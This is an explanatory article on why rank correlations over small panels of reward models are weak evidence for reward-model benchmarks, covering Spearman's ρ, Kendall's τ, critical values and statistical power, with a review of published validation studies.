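# Rank correlations over small sets of reward models and why they mislead

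## What is ranked, and how Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients work

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. It is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. AI developers use these scores in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. They use them to pick the best of several answers, or to train another language model to give answers that score well. That other model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation (here a prompt) to an action (here an answer).

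Developers can choose among many published reward models. The direct way to compare them is to train a policy with each and see which policy turns out best, but this is too expensive to do routinely. Researchers have therefore built tests that need no policy training. To show that such a test is trustworthy, they rank a small set of reward models, often between five and twenty, by the test and by the quality of the policies trained with them. They then report how well the two rankings agree as a single number, usually Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ or Pearson's r. With so few models, that number is much less informative than it seems.

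### From a reward model to a downstream score

The usual training data for a reward model are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, train theirs with the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

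Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a probability of about 73% of being preferred. Other reward models are ordinary language models that receive the criteria in a prompt and write a verdict. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls these models generative and calls those that output a number discriminative.

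Three uses of a reward model give researchers something whose quality they can measure:

- Best-of-N sampling: the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score. The policy itself does not change.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization): the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and many small updates make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point.
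- DPO (direct preference optimization): the reward model scores a stock of answers in advance, researchers form pairs of a better and a worse answer from the scores, and the policy trains on those pairs.

The downstream score is the measured quality of the selected answers or of the trained policy. It can be the share of maths problems solved, a rating from human voters or an evaluation by another language model.

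A static metric evaluates a reward model on a fixed dataset. The most common one is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when each prompt has two answers, and 25% on most RewardBench 2 prompts, which have one correct answer and three wrong ones.

A reward model's high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for it. For a simplified policy that learns from a single prompt, the paper proves that a wrong score does almost no harm if the policy almost never writes the answer being scored. Some wrong scores even help, because training can stall around a mediocre answer that the policy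 often writes, and scoring that answer too low steers the policy away from it. Accuracy counts all these errors equally. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an experiment with successive versions of one reward model also showed that the most accurate version need not be the best one to train with.

### The design of a validation study

Whether a given static metric predicts downstream scores is therefore a question for experiment. The experiment has the same outline in nearly every paper:

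1. The researchers assemble a panel of n reward models and score each one on the static metric.
2. They use each reward model in the same way, with the same starting policy and the same prompts, and so obtain n sets of selected answers or n trained policies.
3. They measure the quality of each result.
4. They now have two lists of n numbers, and they compute a correlation between them.

Scores from two different tests have no common scale, so in the last step Zhou and colleagues convert both lists of scores to ranks and compute Spearman's ρ on the ranks.

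Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, carried out the design with real training and human voters. They used nine reward models and one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all 16 answers; the top answer became the "chosen" one and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. DPO on the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies. The researchers then entered these in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days, with three unmodified models in the same pool. That comes to about 2,032 comparisons per model, but the correlation is still computed over only nine points, one for each reward model.

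The n is small because testing reward models is expensive. Frick and colleagues say they stopped at nine reward models because training and human evaluation are so expensive. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling but only 17 with PPO. In best-of-N, the policy writes its 16 answers per prompt once, and each additional reward model only has to score them. In PPO, each additional reward model requires at least one more training run, and more if the researchers try several settings. Zhou and colleagues considered PPO too slow and unstable, so they used best-of-N with five answers per prompt.

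Best-of-N makes larger panels practical, but it does not show how well the reward models work for training. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark and best-of-N results, while PPO results hardly differed among all the decent reward models. Training also requires choosing when to measure, which best-of-N does not. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained with a specially trained reward model reached a peak rating of 803, higher than the peak of the policy trained with an off-the-shelf one. By step 460, the first policy had fallen to 501 and the second was at 542. The two reward models would therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether a study compared the policies at their best checkpoints or at step 460.

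### Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

Suppose five reward models have the following invented scores. Rank 1 is best, and d is the static rank minus the downstream rank.

| Reward model | Static accuracy (%) | Downstream score | Static rank | Downstream rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 61 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 62 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 72 | 58 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
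| E | 70 | 59 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings.

Kendall's τ works with pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

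τ = (concordant − discordant) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five models form ten pairs. The lists disagree on the order of two pairs, (A, B) and (D, E), and agree on the other eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A τ of 0.6 means that the static metric orders 80% of pairs correctly and 20% wrongly.

Both coefficients change in coarse steps when n is small. If two rankings of five models agree perfectly, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers ρ by 0.1 and τ by 0.2.

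Ties need separate treatment, and they do occur: in Frick and colleagues' results two of the nine policies have the same rating, 1173. The convention is to give tied models the average of the ranks that they occupy together, the midrank. If D and E both scored 58.5 downstream, each would get rank 4.5. The short formula for ρ is then no longer exact, and the safe course is to compute Pearson's correlation on the midranks, which gives 0.872 here instead of 0.875. For τ the usual correction is τ-b:

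τ-b = (concordant − discordant) / √[(n₀ − t₁)(n₀ − t₂)]

where n₀ = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, t₁ the number of pairs with a tie in the first list and t₂ the number with a tie in the second. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant. In the modified example eight pairs are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied downstream, so τ-b = 7/√(10 × 9) ≈ 0.74.

### Why the coefficients are not interchangeable

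The same five models gave a ρ of 0.8 and a τ of 0.6, which is a typical difference. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) lists the values to expect when the data follow a bivariate normal distribution with Pearson correlation r. In large samples ρ tends to (6/π) arcsin(r/2), and the expected τ is (2/π) arcsin(r). For r = 0.8 this gives ρ ≈ 0.79 and τ ≈ 0.59. A paper that reports τ = 0.59 may therefore have found as much agreement as one that reports ρ = 0.79, and a reader who compares the two numbers directly will wrongly conclude that the second found more.

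There is also no fixed conversion between τ and ρ. If the static ranks 1 to 5 correspond to downstream ranks 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, two pairs are discordant, as before, and τ is again 0.6. But the model with static rank 1 has now dropped two places, the squared differences sum to 6, and ρ is 0.7. Squaring makes ρ more sensitive to a single large displacement, while τ only counts the pairs that changed order. For large n, the inequalities in Xu and colleagues' paper allow any ρ between 0.40 and 0.92 when τ is 0.6.

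Pearson's r uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Xu and colleagues present one formula that covers all three coefficients. For every pair of models, it multiplies their difference in one list by their difference in the other, then adds up the products and divides by a normalising term. Differences in raw scores give r, differences in ranks give ρ, and the signs of the differences alone give τ.

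Because r uses the raw scores, one failed policy can change it substantially even if the ranking stays the same. In the table above, r is 0.84. If training with reward model D had gone wrong and the policy had scored 40 instead of 58, D would still be last, and ρ and τ would stay at 0.8 and 0.6, but r would fall to 0.50. Using ranks protects against such an extreme score, but it also makes a gap of a tenth of a point, which may be pure noise, count as much as a gap of ten points.

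Many validation studies report r or its square. *R-Align* (2026), a study of generative reward models, reports r = 0.366 between plain accuracy and downstream performance, and r = 0.947 for a stricter score that also accounts for the logic of the model's reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) fits straight lines through the results of 17 reward models and reports r² above 0.6 for its own benchmark, which corresponds to r above 0.77. Frick and colleagues label their figures as Pearson correlations between "rankings". These values are Spearman's ρ if they correlated ranks, and r if they correlated scores. Comparing studies requires knowing which coefficient each one reports, and where a paper prints the underlying scores, it is best to recompute the same coefficient for all.

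### Item noise and model sampling error

Two different kinds of error affect a coefficient from a validation study, and more data of one sort reduces only one of them.

Item noise is the error in a model's score that comes from testing it on a finite set of prompts. If a reward model with a true accuracy of 75% is tested on 1,000 prompts, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Two reward models one point apart can therefore easily swap places on a new set of prompts. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.14 points and a swap is very unlikely.

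Model sampling error is the error in the correlation that comes from including only a few of the reward models that the study could have included. If a study tests six reward models on 1,000 prompts each, it has 6,000 measurements, but the correlation uses only six pairs of numbers. Using 100,000 prompts per model would make those numbers more exact but wouldn't add any pairs. If another team repeated the study with six other reward models, it would get a different coefficient, perhaps a very different one, even with unlimited prompts.

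The Chatbot Arena experiment shows both errors. The nine policies have ratings between 1172 and 1216, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points. The votes separate the top of the list from the bottom quite clearly, but they do not separate the last four policies, at 1176, 1173, 1173 and 1172, so the order of those four is largely item noise. Ten times as many votes would probably settle much of that order, but there would still be only nine reward models.

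Other ways of refining the scores also leave n, the number of reward models, unchanged. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, averages each reward model's best-of-16 results over four policies before ranking. This is good practice because it makes each model's downstream score steadier and less dependent on one policy, but it does not multiply n by four. Repeating training runs with new random seeds does not increase n either. When n is small, an error bar that reflects only the number of prompts or votes therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

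### Which reward models a coefficient is about

Model sampling error only makes sense relative to a population from which the panel is sampled. Xu and colleagues state that the statistical theory assumes the n pairs are independent draws from one population. Researchers running validation studies instead use whatever models are available and affordable, and their papers rarely name the population. The implicit population is the reward models on which readers will next use the benchmark, including models that do not exist yet. How well the panel represents that population depends on how the researchers selected the models.

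Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent, general-purpose reward models with high scores on an older benchmark because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. They computed their coefficients from strong 2024 reward models used for DPO on one 8-billion-parameter policy, and they say the results hold in the context of that policy and algorithm. The 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment all use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the policy, because PPO with two different tokenizers is complicated to implement. Zhou and colleagues left generative reward models out of their validation, although these hold four of the top five places on their leaderboard.

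The spread of quality in the panel matters as much as the type of model. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness among their top ten reward models, and interpret it as a trade-off. Averaging the published scores for each goal and ranking all 19 models on their leaderboard gives a ρ of about +0.67, because the weak models are weak at both. The same calculation on the ten models with the highest overall scores gives about −0.2. The trade-off may well be real among the best models, but the sign of the coefficient depends on how many weaker models are included.

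Malik and colleagues' PPO results show a similar pattern. The benchmark separated poor reward models from decent ones, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good policies. Adding a few more poor models to the panel would raise the coefficient but wouldn't help a developer choose between two good ones.

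## How many reward models published validation studies use

Most published validation studies rank between six and twenty reward models. Some papers do not state the number, so readers have to infer it from a leaderboard or a p-value. The practice goes back to three papers from October 2024: the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, the RMB benchmark, and a controlled study that trained its own ten reward models. Later studies added larger panels, more training runs and specialised subjects, but rarely reported the uncertainty of the rank correlation.

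### The studies of 2024

Zhou and colleagues built RMB because they doubted that accuracy on existing preference pairs reflects how well a reward model guides a policy. They took prompts from real users and sorted them into 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Fourteen language models wrote answers, and GPT-4 scored each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers used these scores to form about 17,000 preference pairs and about 3,800 lists with one winner and several losers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, which is harder than ranking a single pair correctly.

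For the validation, each discriminative reward model chose the best of five answers, which came either from one policy or from five different small models. Three external benchmarks measured the quality of the chosen answers: MixEval-Hard for questions with known solutions, Arena-Hard for difficult user requests, and AdvBench for safety. The researchers report positive Spearman correlations across these benchmarks, generally higher for the lists than for the pairs, and poor correlations for RewardBench, an older accuracy benchmark. The coefficients appear only in a figure, without uncertainty intervals.

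The paper labels its reward models rm₁ to rmₙ but does not state n. The RMB leaderboard contains eight discriminative reward models, so n is probably eight. Two of the eight are Skywork models and two are InternLM2 models.

Zhou and colleagues also used this panel to test whether to give more weight to preference pairs on which two large language models voted consistently. They found no improvement in the correlation and concluded that such voting may not help. But a panel this small could hardly have shown an improvement. In the published scores for the lists, the weighting only swaps the models in third and fourth place, which were 0.1 percentage points apart. With eight models, swapping two neighbours changes ρ by between 0.02 and 0.17, depending on how far apart the two are in the downstream ranking.

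Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the problem of collecting suitable models by making their own. They trained ten reward models from one base model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. One of the ten then takes the place of human judgement as the "golden" reward model, and the other nine serve as imperfect substitutes. The accuracy of a substitute is the share of answer pairs that it orders as the golden model does. The downstream measure is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves when it follows the substitute:

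[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)]

J is the average golden score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the substitute, and π\* is the policy optimised with the golden model. Each of the ten models is used in turn as the golden one, which gives 90 combinations. Because the same ten models recur throughout and each ranking contains only nine, these combinations are not 90 independent observations.

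Spearman's ρ between accuracy and the downstream measure was 0.753 for best-of-N, with 1,280 answers per prompt, and 0.610 for PPO. Policies whose reward models had similar accuracy differed considerably in quality. Wen and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which a policy that follows an imperfect reward model keeps gaining reward while its true quality improves less or falls.

In the simplest case, a reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Accuracy then determines how much of the gain in reward is real. If d is the real share, the standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives

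accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π

so a reward model with 75% accuracy turns half of the gain in reward into real improvement. The experiments did not follow this curve consistently. When the golden model was the one trained on unflipped labels, the true score hardly dropped as best-of-N optimisation became stronger. When it was the model with 15% flipped labels, the true score declined noticeably for nearly all substitutes, even though the accuracies were similar. Accuracy therefore leaves part of the downstream result undetermined even if researchers measure it perfectly.

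The correlation also depended on which reward models were compared. In additional best-of-N experiments, Wen and colleagues trained one set of reward models from base models of different sizes and another on different amounts of data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, possibly because its models were too similar to one another.

An appendix to the same paper indicates how unstable such coefficients are. The researchers repeated the PPO analysis with the same ten reward models and different penalties for drifting from the starting policy. Spearman's ρ was 0.484 with no penalty and 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05, and they concluded that a moderate penalty strengthens the correlation. However, the main experiment also had no penalty, and its ρ was 0.610. The two no-penalty results for the same models differ by 0.13, about two thirds of the apparent effect of the penalty.

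### What later studies changed

The 2025 studies used larger panels of reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, published that September, introduced CARB, a test of whether reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers. Its 8,576 prompts cover cultural knowledge, values, safety and language across ten cultures, each with its own language. The researchers produced good answers by giving leading language models accurate background material on the culture, and bad answers by deliberately supplying material that did not match. A reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

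The best-of-N validation used 20 reward models. With several policies, each reward model chose from 16 answers per prompt. Three multilingual tests measured the chosen answers. One test has fixed solutions, and GPT-4o graded the answers for the other two. The paper describes the Spearman correlations as strong for CARB and weak for M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench. The values appear only in a figure, as in the RMB study.

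The researchers then trained policies with 17 reward models, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The regression for M-RewardBench had an r² below 0.1 and a p-value above 0.05, and the regression for CARB had a p-value below 0.001. This is stronger evidence than a best-of-N result from eight or nine models, because it covers about twice as many reward models and involved training the policies.

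The choice of reward models still limits what the result means. The twenty models were deliberately varied and had different benchmark scores, and such a spread of quality tends to raise the rank correlation. The panel may also include closely related models. Two versions of one Skywork model are in the top ten on the CARB leaderboard, with average scores of 73.0 and 72.3.

*PRMB*, published in March 2026, applied the design to counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy and again used a small set of reward models. The benchmark draws on 118 cases of six sessions each. The good answer to each prompt is the counsellor's original reply. Ten language models wrote the bad answers, with subtle faults such as judging the client or not listening.

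The best-of-16 validation compared each chosen answer with a counsellor's reply using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. Spearman's ρ was 0.700 (p ≈ 0.036) for PRMB and 0.633 (p ≈ 0.067) for RewardBench 2. The paper concludes that PRMB is the more reliable predictor for this kind of task.

*PRMB* does not state the number of reward models, but both p-values match n = 9, and the leaderboard has nine discriminative reward models. Five are from the Skywork V2 series and three are from InternLM2. The ninth is from neither series, but it builds on Llama 3.1 8B, as does one of the Skywork models.

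With nine models, ρ = 1 − Σd²/120, so the squared rank differences sum to 36 for PRMB and 44 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two adjacent models in one benchmark's ranking can produce this difference of 8 if the models are four places apart in the downstream ranking. This is very little evidence that one benchmark predicts better than the other, although one p-value is below 0.05 and the other is above it.

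Another problem is that the benchmark and the downstream measure, BERTScore, both use counsellors' replies as the standard, so a reward model that simply prefers the counsellors' style could do well on both. *PRMB* acknowledges that BERTScore is a surface-level measure and does not fully capture whether an answer is therapeutically appropriate.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models for images and text, found that benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer improved the selected answers. It compared scorers on eight best-of-N tasks in image captioning and question answering, and on a series of harder questions. In one comparison, a probe (a small scoring component) with 2 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion by 3.6 points, the reverse of their order in benchmark accuracy. The paper also trained two probes on opposite ends of the same data,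 with 15,000 pairs each. Their accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was almost identical, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On another benchmark, the second led on detecting hallucinations by 78.4 to 72.0, while the first led on reasoning by 63.4 to 56.8.

### The studies compared

The table lists the studies that report a correlation or regression over reward models. A study that used two panels has a row for each. Families are counted by developer or model series, and a dash means there is no count.

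| Study | Date | Reward models | Families | Downstream method | Result | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Oct 2024 | Not stated; probably 8 | 6 | Best-of-5 | Spearman, in a figure only | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Oct 2024 | 10, of which 9 per ranking | 1 | Best-of-1,280; PPO | ρ = 0.753; 0.610 | Over test sets, for some results |
| Frick and colleagues | Oct 2024 | 9 | – | DPO and human votes | Pearson, between "rankings" | Intervals for the policies' ratings |
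| Malik and colleagues | June 2025 | 113 | – | Best-of-16 | r = 0.87 | None with the coefficient |
| Malik and colleagues | June 2025 | 17 | – | PPO | Little difference among decent models | – |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Sept 2025 | 20 | – | Best-of-16 | Spearman, in a figure only | None with the coefficient |
| The same study | Sept 2025 | 17 | – | GRPO | r² > 0.6 | p < 0.001 |
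| *R-Align* | Feb 2026 | Not given with the result | At least 3 groups, including its own models | Training with the reward model | r = 0.366; 0.947 | None with the coefficient |
| *PRMB* | March 2026 | Not stated; p-values match 9 | 3 | Best-of-16 | ρ = 0.700 | p ≈ 0.036 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | April 2026 | Coefficients match 6 | – | Best-of-N; PPO | ρ = 0.257; 0.371 | None with the coefficient |

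Nine of these panels have a size that is stated or can be inferred. The median is ten reward models, and only one panel has more than twenty. Panels have not grown steadily over time. The largest date from 2025, but the two most recent studies in the table appear to have used nine and six.

The reward models in a panel are often related. Several in the RMB and PRMB panels come from the same developer, and all ten in the experiment by Wen and colleagues share a base model. Wen and colleagues did this intentionally, so that they could vary the quality of the labels while keeping everything else the same. The PRMB panel includes the Skywork and InternLM2 models because they were available, and they differ mainly in size. On the PRMB leaderboard, the four Skywork models based on Qwen3 rank exactly in order of size, and so do the three InternLM2 models. A positive correlation over such a panel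 may arise largely because bigger reward models do better on both measures.

None of the coefficients in the table has a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of reward models. The two p-values depend on the number of models, but they only concern whether the correlation could be zero and don't give a range of plausible values. The usual calculation also assumes that the models are independent. Wen and colleagues print ± values for some results, such as a correlation of 0.680 ± 0.042 between accuracy on answers written by Mistral-7B and best-of-N results. These values come from 64 repetitions with newly sampled test data but the same ten reward models, so they describe only the noise from sampling test items.

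The wording of the claims varies more than the evidence does. The abstracts of *RMB*, *CARB* and *PRMB* all report "a positive correlation", but none gives the coefficient or the number of reward models. The main texts often make stronger claims. *PRMB* calls its ρ of 0.700 a "strong positive monotonic relationship", and *R-Align* calls its stricter score a "more universal and robust predictor". Wen and colleagues, however, call their own result a "weak positive correlation", although their best-of-N coefficient of 0.753 is higher than PRMB's. Words like "strong" and "weak" therefore don't help readers compare these papers.

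### Why the panels are small

Limited compute is a good reason to use few reward models when each one requires a training run, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. Best-of-N can also require a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues calculate that their version required about 35 million sampled and scored answers, based on 2,733 prompts, 1,280 answers per prompt and ten reward models.

The argument is weaker for best-of-N with 5 or 16 answers, because Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Zhou and colleagues left out the generative reward models because choosing among the answers would have required a great deal of AI feedback, and biases in this feedback could accumulate.

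Papers that omit the number of models or the uncertainty of the coefficient could report both using data the researchers already have. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is not about reward models, but it shows what a study with a small set of models can report. It correlates a measure of harmful behaviour after training with model size, general capability and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in three training environments. It reports two checks for each Spearman coefficient. The first is a 95% bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly picking one training run per model at random and recalculating the coefficient. The second is the leave-one-out range, which gives the lowest and highest coefficients after removing each model in turn.

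The bootstrap intervals for the correlations with model size and capability exclude zero in all three environments. But the bootstrap keeps every model in the set and varies only the training run, so it cannot reveal whether the result depends on a particular model. The leave-one-out range shows this dependence in the PoliticalQA environment, where removing a single model can reduce the correlation with size to 0.12 and the correlation with capability to 0.10. The paper attributes the first drop mainly to a larger model, a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, and the second to the least capable model, a Qwen with 0.5 billion.

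## What chance alone produces with five to twenty models

With only a few reward models, two unrelated rankings can have a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 by chance. To judge a published coefficient, readers need to know how often chance would produce one at least as high. For Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, we can calculate this exactly by counting the possible rankings that do.

### Counting the possible orders

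Suppose a static metric has no relation to downstream quality. If we list n reward models in order of their static scores, each of the n! possible downstream orders is equally likely. Because ρ and τ use only ranks, it does not matter how the underlying scores are distributed. This assumes that the reward models are independent of each other.

Five models have 5! = 120 possible orders. One of them repeats the static order exactly and gives ρ = 1. Four differ from it by a swap of two neighbours, which gives ρ = 0.9, and three differ by two separate swaps, which gives ρ = 0.8. OEIS's *A175929*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists how many orders have each sum of squared rank differences. Adding up its counts gives these probabilities for five models:

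| ρ at least | Orders out of 120 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 21 | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 22.5% |

The first four probabilities match those in *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation*, a table from Worcester Polytechnic Institute. The invented example with models A to E had a ρ of 0.8, and a useless metric would score at least that high in one study out of 15.

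These probabilities are one-sided. A two-sided test also counts negative correlations of the same strength, which doubles the probability because reversing a ranking only changes the sign of ρ. The probability becomes 10/120 (8.3%) for ρ = 0.9 and 2/120 (1.7%) for ρ = 1. With five models, a two-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a perfect ordering, and swapping any two neighbours in the list makes the result non-significant.

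A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers decided in advance to treat a negative correlation as no evidence. But researchers do interpret negative values. *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, takes a coefficient of −0.07 as a sign that a rival benchmark "inadvertently penalizes optimal models". A two-sided test is appropriate for such studies.

### Critical values

The critical value is the lowest coefficient that is significant at a chosen level. The values below are for two-sided tests at the 5% level and come from two University of York tables, *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* and *Upper Critical Values for Kendall’s Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*. The last column converts the threshold for τ into the number of pairs of models that the static metric can put in the wrong order and still reach significance.

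| Models (n) | Critical ρ | Critical τ | Wrongly ordered pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 1 of 15 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.643 | 5 of 28 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.556 | 8 of 36 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.511 | 11 of 45 |
| 15 | 0.521 | 0.390 | 32 of 105 |
| 17 | 0.488 | 0.368 | 43 of 136 |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.326 | 64 of 190 |

The median panel in the published studies has ten reward models. At that size, ρ must be about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a useless metric would reach 0.45 nearly 10% of the time.

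Printed tables of critical values differ slightly. One from the University of Washington gives 0.450 instead of 0.447 for 20 models, and it has no 5% value for five models. That value should be 1, because by the count above, a perfect ordering of five models has a two-sided probability of 1.7%. Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman’s Rank Order Correlation*, notes that introductory textbooks contain inaccurate values and gives exact ones for up to 18 pairs.

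Approximate formulas cause larger errors. A common one converts ρ to

t = ρ √[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

and looks up the result in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. WPI offers this formula for n above 10, but some widely used software applies it to any n by default. For five models and ρ = 0.9 it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037, which looks significant, while the exact value is 0.083. The p-value of 0.036 that *PRMB* reports for its ρ of 0.700 also matches the t formula with nine models. The exact value is about 0.043. That result is still significant, but only just, because 0.700 is itself the critical value for nine models. The next lower possible coefficient, 0.683, would have failed.

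### How widely chance results spread

The variance of a coefficient under pure chance shows how quickly larger panels help. For ρ it is

Var(ρ) = 1/(n − 1)

When one of two rankings of n models is in random order, Spearman's ρ has variance 1/(n − 1), a result that MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* credits to Student, the pseudonym of the statistician William Gosset. To derive it, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the ranks in the two lists minus the average rank. If the b values are in random order, the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ has mean zero and variance (Σa²)(Σb²)/(n − 1). Dividing the sum by √(Σa² Σb²) gives ρ, so the variance of ρ is 1/(n − 1). The derivation works for any two lists of numbers, so Pearson's r has the same variance when one list is in random order, and reporting r instead of ρ does not make a small panel more informative.

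For τ, imagine building the downstream ranking by inserting the models one at a time, in their static order. The k-th model has k possible places, all equally likely, and depending on the place it creates between 0 and k − 1 discordant pairs. The variance of that number is (k² − 1)/12. Adding this up for all n models and rescaling gives the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*:

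Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)]

The standard deviation of ρ is therefore 0.50 with five models, 0.35 with nine and 0.23 with 20. For τ it is 0.41, 0.27 and 0.16. The smaller values for τ do not make it a more precise measure, because τ is usually closer to zero than ρ for the same data.

The spread shrinks slowly, and a panel of nine models must grow to 33 to halve the standard deviation of ρ. The normal distribution with these variances is a usable approximation for more than ten models. For four to ten, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* refers readers to exact tables.

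### How often a useful metric passes the test

Critical values limit how often a useless metric appears useful. Small panels also commonly produce the opposite error, in which a useful metric fails to reach significance. A study's power is the probability that it finds a significant result when a real correlation of a given size exists.

Suppose a static metric has a ρ of 0.5 across the whole population of relevant reward models. The coefficient from a panel of n models will differ from 0.5 because of model sampling error. Statisticians usually estimate the size of this error by transforming the coefficient with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, which makes it roughly normally distributed. The transformed value has a mean of about atanh(0.5) = 0.549 and a variance of about (1 + 0.5²/2)/(n − 3), so its standard deviation is 0.433 for nine models. A significant result must be at least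 1.96 standard deviations above zero, or 0.849 on the transformed scale. A study with nine models would therefore detect this useful metric only about 24% of the time.

The same approximation gives the number of models needed for 80% power, a conventional target:

n ≈ 3 + (1 + ρ²/2) × [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(ρ)]²

| True ρ | Power with 9 models | Power with 20 models | Models needed for 80% power |
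|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 24% | 89 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 57% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 89% | 16 |
| 0.8 | 65% | 98% | 12 |

The figures for nine models are rough because the normal approximation is least accurate for small panels. They still show that panels of the usual size can reliably detect only very strong relationships. Of the published panels, only the 113 reward models in Malik and colleagues' best-of-N experiment would give 80% power to detect a true ρ of 0.3.

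Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With nine models, a positive ρ must be at least 0.700 to be significant. If the true value is 0.5, every significant positive result is too high by at least 0.2, and under the approximation above such results average about 0.8. If the true value is 0.3, every significant positive result is more than twice the true value. With 20 models, the threshold drops to 0.447, and significant results for a true ρ of 0.5 average about 0.6.

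This exaggeration arises whenever authors, reviewers or readers give more attention to significant coefficients than to the rest, even if the researchers are honest and make no mistakes. A developer who selects a benchmark because of a significant ρ of 0.8 from nine reward models should expect a lower correlation with the next nine.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that a metric is useless. With nine models, a metric with a true ρ of 0.5 fails to reach significance three times out of four. *PRMB* reports a high ρ of 0.633 for RewardBench 2, but its panel was too small to distinguish that from chance. The cultural-awareness study has somewhat better evidence against M-RewardBench, with 17 trained policies and an r² below 0.1. Even at that size, a true correlation of 0.5 would fail to reach significance nearly half the time.

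### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models recognise what an individual user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user would like the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that deliberately avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, but the answers that avoid the points scored below 1.5 out of 5 on the user's points.

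The researchers scored 22 reward models on the benchmark but used only six for the downstream validation, three from Skywork and three from InternLM2. The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Best-of-N used 16 answers per question. Another language model judged how well the answers from best-of-N and from the PPO-trained policies covered each user's points.

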